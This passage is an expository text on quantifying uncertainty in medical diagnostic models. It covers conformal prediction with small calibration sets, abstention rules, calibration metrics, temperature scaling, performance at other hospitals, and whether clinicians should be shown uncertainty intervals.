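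The developers must not use the calibration patients to make any earlier choice about the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of someone who picks whichever of two trained models has the lower error on the calibration data. The guarantee no longer holds, because the chosen model may have fit those patients well by chance and will fit new ones less well. A clinic that searches over 20 settings therefore needs separate patients for validation and calibration, which leaves fewer for training. *Full conformal prediction* uses all the patients for both training and calibration, but the developers must retrain the network for every possible diagnosis of every new patient, which means two training runs per patient if there are two possible diagnoses.

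The guarantee also does not settle disagreements between equally accurate networks. Suppose two of them give the same woman probabilities of malignancy of 0.80 and 0.25, and q is 0.60 for both. The first network's set is "malignant" and the second's is "benign". Each network's sets contain the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either answer for her.

### Fifty calibration patients

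The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over new patients. A clinic draws only one calibration sample, and a different 50 women would have given a different cutoff. If the women are independent draws from one population and no scores tie, the share of future patients covered by a given cutoff follows a beta distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(46, 5)

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives this law for an unlimited run of future patients. It applies to every network because only the ranks matter, so one can treat the scores as random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage is then simply the 46th smallest of 50 such numbers. Its mean is 46/51 ≈ 0.90, and its standard deviation is

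√(0.902 × 0.098 / 52) ≈ 0.041

The theorem fixes only the mean coverage. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains, the lower tail of the coverage distribution shows how often an unlucky calibration sample gives low coverage. With 50 calibration patients, the chance that true coverage is below 90% is 43%, with an 11% chance that it is below 85% and a 2% chance that it is below 80%. With 500 calibration patients, the standard deviation of coverage would fall to 0.013, but this clinic has only 500 patients in total.

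Developers can guard against an unlucky sample by choosing a higher cutoff. If they use the 49th score instead of the 46th, the chance of covering less than 90% falls from 43% to about 3%. Average coverage rises to 96%, but more women get both diagnoses.

A clinic also can't easily tell afterwards whether the sample was unlucky. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that a small test set adds variation to the measured coverage. With 75 test patients, the standard deviation rises from 0.041 to 0.053, so a clinic that measures 84% has little evidence that anything went wrong.

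### Nine cancers

Overall coverage can be high even when the sets miss many cancers. In a screening programme where 1% of women have cancer, sets that always contain only "benign" have 99% coverage. At the breast clinic, where a third of the lumps are malignant, sets that cover 98% of the benign lumps but only 74% of the cancers still reach 90% overall.

The remedy is to set a separate cutoff for each diagnosis. To decide whether "malignant" belongs in a new woman's set, the developers compare the misfit score for that label only with the scores of calibration patients who had cancer. The guarantee then applies separately to women with cancer and women with benign lumps.

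The relevant sample size is therefore the number of cancers. With nine cancers, the cutoff is in position 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it is the highest score. With eight, the position is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth score. The method then has no cutoff for cancer and must put "malignant" in every woman's set. A 95% target requires at least 19 cancers, and a 99% target requires at least 99.

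The clinic's 50 calibration patients would include about 17 cancers. The position is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, rounded up to 17, so the cutoff again depends on a single woman, the cancer patient to whom the network gave the lowest probability of malignancy. If that probability was 0.04, every later patient at 0.04 or above will have "malignant" on her list. In the screening programme, the developers would need about 900 calibration women to expect nine cancers. The method is not useful for the rarest tumours, because a classifier with only one calibration case of lymphoma would have to list "lymphoma" for every patient.

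Such a list does at least expose the shortage of data, which a softmax output of 0.001 for lymphoma would hide.

### One woman, one subgroup, another hospital

The 90% coverage is an average over patients, so this particular woman's list may have a lower chance of being right. The network may usually be wrong on images like hers, while easier patients keep the average at 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when measurements are so detailed that no two patients match exactly, no method can guarantee 90% for every individual without further assumptions and still be informative.

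The data contain nobody with exactly her image, so they cannot rule out that all women with that image have the diagnosis to which the network gives a low probability. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for her whatever the truth is must therefore include that diagnosis at least 90% of the time, and the same applies to every other woman and every other diagnosis. A method that ignored the images, listing both diagnoses for a random 90% of women and nothing for the rest, would meet the guarantee just as well.

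Developers can guarantee coverage within subgroups if they define the groups without using the calibration data. Overall coverage of 90% could mean 92% for nine-tenths of patients and 72% for the rest. *Mondrian conformal prediction* prevents this by using a separate cutoff for each group, but each group then needs its own calibration patients. Three scanners, two age groups and two diagnoses make 12 groups. Nine patients in each would require 108 women, or more if they are not spread evenly across the groups.

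Patients at another hospital may not be exchangeable with those used to set the cutoffs, and the effect on the guarantee depends on what has changed. If the second hospital sees fewer cancers, but cancers and benign lumps look the same as before, separate cutoffs for the two classes remain valid because each is set using only cases of its own class. A single overall cutoff loses its guarantee. A new scanner changes the images themselves, so neither kind of cutoff is guaranteed to remain valid.

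*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) partly addresses this by weighting the calibration patients when computing the cutoff, so developers can give more weight to those they expect to resemble the new patients. The guarantee still weakens depending on how much the two groups differ after weighting, which the second hospital usually doesn't know. Weighting also makes a small sample effectively smaller. A more direct solution is to compute a new cutoff from 50 of the second hospital's own patients. This doesn't require retraining the network, but the hospital has to wait for those patients' diagnoses to be confirmed.

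Even at the original clinic, the guarantee applies only to the recorded diagnosis. If pathologists mislabel some lumps, the prediction sets still contain the recorded label 90% of the time, but may contain the true diagnosis less often.

### When the model gives no answer

When there are only two possible diagnoses, a set that contains both leaves the decision to the doctor. The clinic could show only the sets with a single diagnosis, but the 90% guarantee would not hold for those sets alone. Suppose 40 of 100 women get both diagnoses, 60 get one, and 10 of the 100 sets miss the right diagnosis. A set with both diagnoses can't miss, so all 10 misses are among the 60 single diagnoses, and about 17% of those are wrong.

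Developers who want a model to abstain usually set a limit on its uncertainty directly. They can limit the entropy of the output or the disagreement within an ensemble. The unanimous ensembles described earlier are the strictest case of the latter. *A Dirichlet Distribution-Based Trust-Adaptive Ensemble Approach* (Harib, Fouad and Mahmoud, 2026) combines eight pretrained models for children's X-rays and includes "Indeterminate" among the possible results. For a single network and a yes-or-no diagnosis, an entropy limit is equivalent to withholding predictions with probabilities near 0.5. A limit of 0.88 bits, for example, withholds those between about 0.30 and 0.70.

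A stricter limit on uncertainty reduces both the errors among the model's answers and the share of cases it answers, so each figure means little without the other. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* reports both for a model that sorts MRI images into three types of tumour and "no tumour". The model withheld an answer when its highest probability was below 0.6 or its entropy was above 1.0 (using natural logarithms).

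| | All images | Answered | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 982 | 18 |
| Errors | 34 | 22 | 12 |
| Error rate | 3.4% | 2.2% | 67% |

The model was wrong on two-thirds of the images it withheld, so the rule was clearly better than withholding at random. A perfect rule that withheld 18 images would have reduced the error rate to 1.6%. The actual rule missed 22 errors because the model gave them high confidence, and no rule based on that confidence can catch them without also withholding many correct answers.

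The result is less certain than it appears in the table. It comes from one training run with an unrecorded seed, and a model from another run might have made different errors and withheld different images. The developers may also have chosen the two limits using the test images, which would make the rule look better than it is. Because they did not keep the individual probabilities, nobody can check how other limits would have performed. Even with 1,000 test images, the 95% interval for the share of errors caught runs from 21% to 52%.

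A small clinic would be even less certain of the error rate. If it tested a rule on 50 patients and the rule gave an answer for 35, all correct, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rule's error rate when it answers would still extend to 10%.

### Thirty per cent of the findings

Abstention has been tested on a larger scale in chest X-ray networks. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025) compared an entropy limit with a rule based on confidence intervals, and the entropy limit gave the higher average AUC. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes the version published that year. When the network classified 70% of cases and abstained on the rest, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose by 0.07 to 0.09 for four findings on one dataset. The balanced error fell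 by between 25% and 36%, which implies that it started at about 0.25 and remained substantial.

The summary of a revised manuscript in ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026) reports a wider range of gains, from 0.04 to 0.09, on 11,212 test images. It also reports a benefit on two other datasets and on test images from a dataset left out of training. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

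The network abstains on individual findings, so radiologists may have to check more than 30% of the X-rays even at a 70% answer rate. If it withholds 30% of the answers for each of four findings independently, 76% of X-rays will have at least one answer missing (1 − 0.7⁴). If the missing answers always occur on the same X-rays, the share is only 30%. The time radiologists save depends on this overlap, which the answer rate doesn't measure.

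### Who goes to the doctor?

A model that abstains can also raise its accuracy mainly by answering for healthy patients. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images of the digestive tract under a change of resolution. When the model answered only the 25% of images it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 68% to 85%. Specificity reached 98.5%, but sensitivity rose only from 46% to 61%, so the model still missed 39% of the abnormal images among those it answered. High confidence was a much better sign of accuracy without the change of resolution. On a random split of the images, the most confident 25% of answers were all correct.

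According to the study, experts must review the other 75% of images, which contained most of the abnormal ones. The reported accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that abnormal images were only slightly more common among these referrals than among the rest. Roughly four in ten images were abnormal overall, compared with a little over a third of those not referred.

The mix of patients also affects headline figures. In *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, Hall (2026) reports a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6% for a system that indicates how reliable the AI's reading of a mammogram is. This means 5.4% of the women with a negative result had cancer. In a screening population where 1% have cancer, calling every woman healthy would be wrong for only 1%. The figures must therefore come from a group with far more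 cancers, and they do not show how the system would perform in ordinary screening.

How often a model should abstain depends on what a referral costs. *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy* assigns a cost of 2 to a missed tumour, 1 to a false alarm and 0.15 to an abstention. If the probability of a tumour, p, is well calibrated, the expected costs are:

| Decision | Expected cost |
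|---|---|
| Answer "benign" | 2p |
| Answer "malignant" | 1 − p |
| Abstain | 0.15 |

"Benign" has the lowest expected loss when the probability of malignancy is below 0.075, and "malignant" does when it is above 0.85. Between these limits, the model should abstain. The woman with the breast lump has a predicted probability of 0.80, so she would go to a doctor without an answer from the model. If the loss for abstaining were 0.30, the limits would be 0.15 and 0.70, and the model would answer "malignant" for her. The cystoscopy study instead searched for the best limits on 287 validation images. Its search ranges allow 1,071 pairs of limits, so luck could influence the choice, as it does in a search over hyperparameters.

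A single penalty for every abstention also doesn't account for which patients are affected. In the kidney-injury example, Asian patients were a small share of the dataset and had much wider intervals than White patients. A rule that withheld the risk estimates with the widest intervals would probably refer a much larger share of Asian patients than of White patients. They would benefit if a specialist saw them promptly, but in an overstretched hospital they would wait longer than everyone else. Allowing wider intervals for Asian patients would even out the referrals but give those patients less reliable answers.

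## How can stated uncertainty be checked with few patients?

A rule for withholding uncertain results works only if the stated uncertainty is right, and one patient is not enough to check that. A biopsy shows whether the woman with the breast lump has cancer, but it cannot show whether 0.80 was the right probability, because one in five lumps correctly given 0.80 is benign. Developers therefore count how many of the patients the model gave a probability of about 0.80 had cancer. With few patients, the count is a rough guide. If 0.80 is right for each of ten women, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer of them have cancer.

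### Calibration plots and two scores

A *calibration plot* extends this count to the whole range of probabilities. Developers group the patients into bins by stated probability, then plot the share of each bin that had the disease against the bin's average probability. The points lie close to the diagonal if the model is well calibrated. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) describes two ways to form the bins, with equal widths or with equal numbers of patients.

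Suppose the breast clinic's 75 test women fall into three bins.

| Women | Average stated probability | Cancers | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 7 | 0.35 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 12 | 0.80 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the stated and observed figures, weighted by the number of patients in each bin:

ECE = (40 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.10 + 15 × 0.05) / 75 ≈ 0.063

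Opposite errors within a bin cancel out. If half the women in a bin get a probability that is 0.1 too high and the other half one that is 0.1 too low, the plot and the ECE both look perfect. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) notes that using too few bins can understate the error for this reason. Even the customary 15 equal-width bins may not be enough, because most of an image network's predictions tend to fall in one or two of them. The ECE also doesn't measure how well the model distinguishes women with cancer from those without. A model that gave every woman at the clinic a probability of one third, the overall share of cancers, would be well calibrated but couldn't help identify which women have cancer.

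The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for cancer and 0 for a benign lump. An output of 0.80 adds 0.04 if the woman has cancer and 0.64 if she doesn't. Poor calibration and poor separation both worsen the score, so the score alone can't show which is at fault. Keerthana and Hussain's genetic-disease network had a Brier score comparable to those of four simpler methods, but its ECE of 0.076 was worse than any of theirs. The score also depends on how common the disease is. Giving everyone the overall rate as their probability scores 0.22 at the breast clinic and 0.01 in a screening programme where 1% have cancer, although in neither place does it separate people with cancer from those without.

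### Error against answer rate

Neither score measures whether the model is least certain about the patients it gets wrong. To test that, developers rank patients from the model's most certain prediction to its least certain, then plot how the error rate changes as more of them are included. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) summarises this curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. The paper's system combines five networks and sorts thyroid images into three groups: no needle biopsy, needle biopsy, or review by a radiologist.

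The curve depends only on how the uncertainties are ranked, so it stays the same if they are all ten times too small. In its usual form, it also weights a missed cancer and a false alarm equally.

The area is fragile in a small test set. An error on the most certain of 75 patients raises the error rate at every point of the curve, and adds

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/75) / 75 ≈ 0.065

to the area. The same error on the least certain patient adds 0.0002. For comparison, the whole area in the thyroid study was between 0.03 and 0.05, depending on the measure of uncertainty. Sadib and colleagues also report a version that divides the errors by all patients instead of only those answered, which would reduce the 0.065 to 0.013.

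### No errors among 30 patients

Suppose the classifier marks 30 of the 75 test women as certain and is right about all 30. If the true error rate for such women is e, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − e)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore 9.5%, so almost one in ten "certain" diagnoses could be wrong. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 patients without an error. These limits also assume that the developers defined "certain" before they looked at the test results.

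On a second dataset, the thyroid system advised against a biopsy for six images, and all six nodules were benign. Its negative predictive value was therefore 100%, but by the same formula, its true error rate could be as high as 39%. Sadib and colleagues call the 100% figure statistically imprecise.

### Why a perfect model has a calibration error

The ECE is biased upwards in small samples because it ignores the direction of each gap, so a bin with too many cancers by chance and a bin with too few both add to the total. In the clinic's three bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.06, almost the same as the 0.063 in the example. With patients spread evenly over ten bins, such a model would average 0.10 with 100 patients, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000.

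*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) distinguishes the bias in estimates of calibration error from ordinary variation, which developers can estimate by resampling their patients. The bias is harder to estimate because it is systematic, and it depends on the number of patients and the number of bins into which predictions are grouped. Using fewer bins reduces the effect of chance but lets more real errors cancel within each bin.

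The thyroid results fit this pattern. The ECE averaged 0.030 in five test groups of 1,000 images and was 0.014 when Sadib and colleagues pooled all 5,000. Gaps due to chance should shrink by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.2, and the ECE fell by a factor of about 2.1. But each group had its own ensemble, so some of the fall may come from real errors in opposite directions that cancelled when the groups were pooled.

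Intervals around a calibration error need the same care. *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, the study of head and neck cancer, used a version of the ECE with at least 25 patients in each bin. With 85 test patients, the calibration error for two-year survival with Monte Carlo dropout was 0.10 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.21). The estimate would be expected to fall near the bottom of the interval, as it does here, if the interval came from resampling, because resampling adds chance differences between predicted and observed survival to those already in the data.

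*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) presents a method for this problem that uses squared gaps. Its interval includes zero only if the estimate is small enough to be consistent with perfect calibration. A small team can also run a simpler check. They assume the stated probabilities are right, use them to simulate the test patients' diagnoses thousands of times, and compute the ECE each time. For the clinic's 75 women, only about one simulation in twenty would give an ECE above roughly 0.1. The observed 0.063 is therefore no evidence of poor calibration, though a sample this small could miss a moderate fault.

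### Temperature scaling

If a model proves overconfident, developers can correct its probabilities without retraining it. *Temperature scaling* divides every raw score by one number, T, before the logistic function turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score / T))

The developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on patients they kept out of training. With T = 2, the woman's raw score of 1.39 gives a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.80. The order of the patients and the AUC stay the same, but referrals can change. For example, a raw score of −1 gives 0.27 with T = 1, below the clinic's threshold of 0.30, but 0.38 with T = 2.

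Temperature scaling doesn't change a probability of 0.50, so it can't correct the predictions at a hospital where cancer is rarer and 0.50 should be 0.33. It also applies one correction to the whole dataset, as *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* points out, so it doesn't show which patients' results are doubtful.

Estimating one number takes far fewer patients than training a network, but there is no fixed minimum. Suppose a model is already well calibrated, half the patients have cancer, and the raw scores follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2. Standard theory for logistic regression then gives the range in which the woman's "corrected" 0.80 would fall 95% of the time.

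| Patients used to fit T | Range of the corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.65 to 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 500 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

With 50 patients, the correction could easily make a good model worse. The clinic would also need other patients to test whether the correction had worked.

*Isotonic regression* is more flexible because it replaces the formula with a rising series of steps fitted to the data, but this means estimating more values from the same patients. In *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2026) tried both corrections on networks that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from a wrist sensor. For an ensemble of their larger network, isotonic regression lowered the ECE from 0.074 to 0.050, while temperature scaling left it almost unchanged at 0.075. But isotonic regression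 also reduced the share of fibrillation recordings that the ensemble identified from 61% to 46%, so choosing a correction by ECE alone would have led to more missed cases.

### Which method wins?

Four recent comparisons on medical data had different results. In the table, "plain confidence" is the highest probability a model gives to any diagnosis, and test-time augmentation means averaging the model's outputs over altered copies of the same image.

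| Study | Data | Training runs | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Accuracy* | 242,000 retinal images, three diseases | One ensemble of five classifiers for each disease and network | Ranking errors: test-time augmentation for glaucoma and macular degeneration, plain confidence for diabetic disease |
| Sadib and colleagues | 5,000 thyroid images | Five networks in each of five test rounds | Ranking errors: plain confidence |
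| Bench and colleagues | 15,377 test recordings from 24 people | One version of each method on two networks | ECE: isotonic regression; matching entropy to error rate: uncorrected ensembles |
| *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures* | 241 and 85 test patients | Ten networks in each ensemble | Matching certainty to accuracy: ensembles; calibration error: no clear winner |

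In the heart data, all 9,580 test recordings without fibrillation came from five people, so a method that worked well on those five would appear to work well on thousands of recordings.

The results conflict most over ensembles. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review, recommends ensembles with a later calibration step as the default and reports no method that consistently beats them. Yet in the retinal study, the spread of the ensemble's probabilities was worse than plain confidence at ranking errors in all nine combinations of disease and network. With one glaucoma network and an error rate of 5%, the model could answer for 44% of images using plain confidence, but only 17.5% using the ensemble's spread. *probly* (2026) also found a single network highly competitive at this task on everyday photographs.

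Separating an ensemble's average from its spread resolves much of the conflict. Spread measures only disagreement, so it misses the many errors that occur where the networks agree that a case is unclear. The thyroid study supports this explanation. Its area under the error curve (lower is better) was 0.045 for mutual information, which also measures only disagreement, and 0.031 for the confidence of the ensemble's average. A single network's confidence gave 0.032, so the ensemble helped slightly when cases were ranked by the confidence of its average. In the retinal ensembles, the members also shared a frozen network, which left little room for their predictions to differ.

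Calibration can also improve while separation gets worse. For macular degeneration, test-time augmentation lowered the AUC of a retinal foundation model from 0.883 to 0.810, but its ECE fell from 0.276 to 0.173 and its uncertainty ranked errors better. The initial ECE was probably high because the developers gave the rarer class extra weight in training, which pushes up the predicted probability of a rare disease.

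The head and neck study also tested whether uncertainty falls with more training patients, as textbooks say epistemic uncertainty should. It repeated the experiment ten times with growing training sets. The AUC improved, but the entropy of the predictions stayed level or rose slightly. The researchers suspect that models trained on few patients underestimate how unpredictable the outcome is. If so, a small clinic's model could look more certain than a better model trained on more patients.

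### At another hospital

Only one of the four comparisons, by Sadib and colleagues, tested its methods at a separate hospital. It used 614 thyroid images from a second dataset and kept the networks, calibration and thresholds fixed.

| | Original dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| ECE | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31% | 63% |
| Malignant share of those recommended for biopsy | 95% | 62% |

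The mix of patients explains part of the ECE of 0.190, which is too large to be due to chance in 614 images. In the original dataset 71.5% of the nodules were malignant, against 38.4% in the second. If the nodules otherwise looked the same, a nodule with a correct 0.80 probability of malignancy in the original dataset would have a probability of only 0.50 in the second. This difference in the mix would not have lowered the AUC, so the images must have differed too. The system did send more cases to radiologists, which is the right response to unfamiliar images, but its remaining recommendations were much less reliable. With the stricter setting that the researchers had originally chosen for this test, 84% of the images went to a radiologist and 77% of the biopsy recommendations were correct.

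Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi (2026) found an even larger drop in a glaucoma study that is also titled *Beyond Accuracy*. They compared six types of model on four small public datasets, with five random seeds. The best hybrid model's average AUC was 0.90 within a dataset and 0.58 across datasets. They conclude that none of the models should be used at a new site without local validation or recalibration. In *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound*, a study of outlining tumours, accuracy also fell on a second dataset, but uncertainty was higher in the less accurate regions.

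### When the experts disagree

All these checks assume that the recorded diagnosis is correct. A biopsy usually settles the diagnosis of a breast lump, but in other tasks the recorded diagnosis is one person's judgement. Alhasson and colleagues describe reading retinal photographs for glaucoma as subjective, and cite a review that found inconsistent labelling standards across public datasets. In the head and neck study, physicians rated the patients' swallowing problems, and patients rated their own dry mouth.

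Suppose a classifier gives each of 20 eyes a 0.95 probability of glaucoma. One specialist diagnoses glaucoma in 19 of them and another in 14. The model is perfectly calibrated against the first specialist's diagnoses but badly overconfident against the second's, which find the disease in only 70% of the eyes. A confidence interval allows for the chance selection of patients but not for the choice of specialist.

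Labeling by majority vote hides disagreement among specialists and can reward overconfidence. If two of three specialists diagnose glaucoma in an eye, the majority label is 1. A model that predicts a 0.67 probability of glaucoma gets a Brier score of 0.11, while a model that predicts 1.00 gets a perfect 0. Scoring the models against each specialist's diagnosis and averaging the results favors the first model, which gets 0.22 while the second gets 0.33.

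Developers with several readings per image should therefore report calibration against each reader as well as against the vote. The share of specialists who vote for disease is not the probability of disease, because all three can miss the same early case. Only later evidence, such as years of follow-up, can correct an error they share.

### A diagnosis is not a quantity

Measurement science has had rules for stating uncertainty for decades, but they were written for quantities such as lengths and masses, which can be reported as an average with a standard deviation. Diagnoses such as melanoma and eczema are named categories, so they can't be averaged. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for stating uncertainty about such categories. Bilson and Cox work at the National Physical Laboratory,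 the United Kingdom's measurement institute.

They treat the full list of probabilities, one for each possible diagnosis, as the complete statement of uncertainty. A single summary figure is optional. It should be zero only when one diagnosis has a probability of 1, and highest when all the diagnoses are equally likely. Several formulas meet these conditions but give different figures for the same patient, so a report of "uncertainty 0.4" is nearly meaningless unless it names the formula. On a scale from 0 to 1, the uncertainty of the woman's 0.80 is 0.27 by the universal variation ratio, 0.40 by Wilcox's variation ratio, 0.64 by the index of qualitative variation and 0.72 by entropy.

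With more than two diagnoses, a single-number summary of uncertainty can also omit information a doctor needs. In one of Bilson and colleagues' examples with six categories, the leading category has a probability of 0.50 and the other five have 0.10 each. In another, two categories have 0.50 and 0.46, and the other four are close to zero. Wilcox's ratio is 0.60 for both examples because it uses only the highest probability. A doctor would investigate patients with these results differently, because only the second result nearly rules out four of the six diagnoses. Bilson and colleagues' framework also ignores the order of the categories, so it suits types of tumour better than stages of cancer.

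Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty, which together cover all seven described earlier except a change of hospital. They applied the framework to atrial fibrillation with a network trained on 110 people and tested on 24. The network misclassified 21% of the test recordings. It scored 0.62 on a version of the Brier score where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than using the overall frequencies. They used Monte Carlo dropout, which they acknowledge ignores the choice of model and does not explicitly include measurement uncertainty. The framework also assumes that new patients resemble the training patients, and the thyroid and glaucoma results show that this assumption is unsafe at another hospital.

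The framework gives developers a consistent way to state probabilities but does not ensure that they are correct. Measurement bodies have also not yet agreed on a standard for categories.

### What a full statement would list

A full uncertainty statement for a diagnostic model would give the list of probabilities and the evidence for them. For the woman with the breast lump, it might look like this.

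| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Probability of each diagnosis | Malignant 0.80, benign 0.20 |
| Range across rebuilt models | 0.25 to 0.91 in five models |
| What the developers varied | Training patients and random seed |
| What they did not vary | Network design, ultrasound operator, scanner, possible labelling errors |
| Calibration | ECE 0.063 in three bins; a perfect model would average about 0.06 |
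| Errors among "certain" results | 0 of 30; upper limit 9.5% |
| Test patients | 75 women, 25 with cancer, all from this clinic |
| Reference diagnosis | Biopsy or follow-up |
| Tests at other hospitals | None |

The entries about the test patients are the same for every new patient, so the developers can prepare them once. The probabilities and the range must be computed for each new patient, so the clinic must keep all the rebuilt models and run them. If the developers haven't measured a source of uncertainty, the statement should list it as unmeasured, because a reader could otherwise assume that it doesn't matter.

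## Should clinicians be told the uncertainty, and in what form?

A radiologist with a full clinic won't read a nine-row uncertainty statement for every patient, so someone has to decide which rows she sees. Some statisticians would show her only the first row, the probability itself.

### The case for showing it

In their paper on the uncertainty of risk estimates, Riley and colleagues disagree and recommend that every clinical prediction model indicate how uncertain its predictions are, even if clinicians will act on a single figure. Their most basic reason is that a single figure doesn't show how much the estimate depends on the sample. They see no reason to exempt risk estimates, since drug trials are already expected to report a confidence interval around the drug's effect.

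Riley and colleagues give several other reasons. Journal reviewers and the bodies that write clinical guidelines could rate a model lower if its intervals are very wide. Wide intervals can also reveal unfairness. In a study by Fanconi and colleagues of cancer patients starting chemotherapy, which Riley and colleagues cite, predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups. Finally, patients ask doctors how sure they are, and doctors can't answer if they have only the 0.80.

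### The case against

The main objection is that a probability already expresses uncertainty. If a model puts a patient's risk of dying within five years at 0.3, the doctor can say that about 30 of 100 similar people would die in that time, but nobody knows whether this patient will be one of them. If the doctor adds that the 30 might be 20 or 45, the patient has to understand uncertainty about an uncertainty. Gerds and Kattan, whom Riley and colleagues cite as opponents, argue in their textbook *Medical Risk Prediction Models* (2021) that confidence intervals around predicted probabilities have limited use, mainly because they are hard to interpret.

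Patients' difficulty with the arithmetic is only part of the problem. No biopsy can measure one woman's risk of cancer more precisely or show whether the interval around it was right, as a larger trial could for a drug's effect.

The usual interval also leaves out most of what could change the estimate. Barreñada and colleagues trained models of ovarian cancer on samples of 10,000 simulated patients and applied them to 100 real ones. When only the sample changed, the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates spanned 0.04 on average. When they also varied the modelling method, the way of measuring tumours and the hospital that the training data represented, the average span was 0.39. A doctor who saw only the narrower interval would think the patient's risk was known almost exactly.

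This is a good argument against presenting a narrow interval as proof of precision, but it doesn't justify hiding a wide one. If changing the sample alone moves a woman's estimate from 0.22 to 0.94, accounting for other sources of uncertainty is unlikely to make the estimate more reliable.

### Does a decision need more than the expected risk?

Decision theory supplies the most precise objection. Suppose a man is considering a prostate biopsy. Let H be the harm of a needless biopsy, p his risk of cancer, and t the risk at which he would be indifferent between having the biopsy and not having it. His expected gain from the biopsy is then

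gain = H × (p / t − 1)

The gain is linear in p, so if p is uncertain, only its average matters. With a threshold of 0.05, the expected gain is 0.2H both for a man whose risk is known to be 0.06 and for a man whose risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.11. Both should have the biopsy, so showing an interval around the risk would only be a distraction.

Riley and colleagues reply that developers often calculate the wrong expected risk. In the prostate example described earlier, the fitted equation treats its estimated weights as exact. It put the man's risk at 0.051, just above his threshold of 0.05. The average of his bootstrap estimates was 0.047, below the threshold, which reversed the advice.

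The reversal is tentative, because a bootstrap average only approximates the expected risk that the formula needs, which in a Bayesian analysis is the average over the posterior. The standard correction for bootstrap bias would raise the estimate instead of lowering it. If rebuilt models average 0.004 below the original, the original is probably about 0.004 below the true risk, which suggests a risk of 0.055. The choice also matters little for this man, because at a risk of 0.047 the biopsy would do him a net harm of 0.06H on average, or 6% of the harm of one needless biopsy.

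The principle is still right, and *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing* (Gelman, 2024) gives a cleaner example. An innovation costs $10,000 to adopt, and prior knowledge suggests that its benefit is probably within about $100,000 of zero. If the estimated benefit has a standard error of $10,000, adoption pays when the estimate exceeds $10,100. If the standard error is $100,000, the estimate has to exceed $20,000, because a noisier estimate should be trusted less. The decision depends only on the expected benefit, but calculating the expected benefit requires knowing the uncertainty.

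The spread also matters when the man can find out more before deciding. Suppose the man with the two possible risks could use a better model to find out which one is right. If his risk is 0.01, he would skip the biopsy and gain nothing, and if it is 0.11, he would have the biopsy and gain 1.2H. His expected gain rises from 0.2H to 0.6H. For the man whose risk is definitely 0.06, a better model of the same measurements would add nothing. Riley and colleagues accept that the expected risk should guide the immediate decision, and see the spread as a guide to whether more information is worth seeking.

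### When the interval changes nothing

CRASH, an online tool for patients with a traumatic brain injury, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. Riley and colleagues note that every value in this range means a high risk, so the interval doesn't change the doctor's advice, but it is still useful to know that the advice is stable. IMPACT, another tool for the same injury, shows no interval, so its users can't tell whether a risk of 0.59 could as easily have been 0.1.

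Whether an interval matters depends on the patient as well as the interval's width. In another of Riley and colleagues' examples, a man's estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.005, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.10, less than half as wide as the CRASH interval. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might decide that even 0.10 is too low to justify a biopsy. A healthy man of 40, who could gain decades from early treatment, might ask for another test.

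Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, compare two patients' risks of heart disease without considering how far each estimate is from a treatment threshold. The first patient has an estimated risk of 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points across bootstrap models; the second has 65% and 15.3. They suggest flagging the second patient for more information because the spread is wider. But if treatment started at 50% and the estimates followed a bell curve, the first patient's treatment would depend more on the choice of model, because about 25% of the models would put that patient below the threshold, compared with 16% for the second.

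### Six displays for one woman

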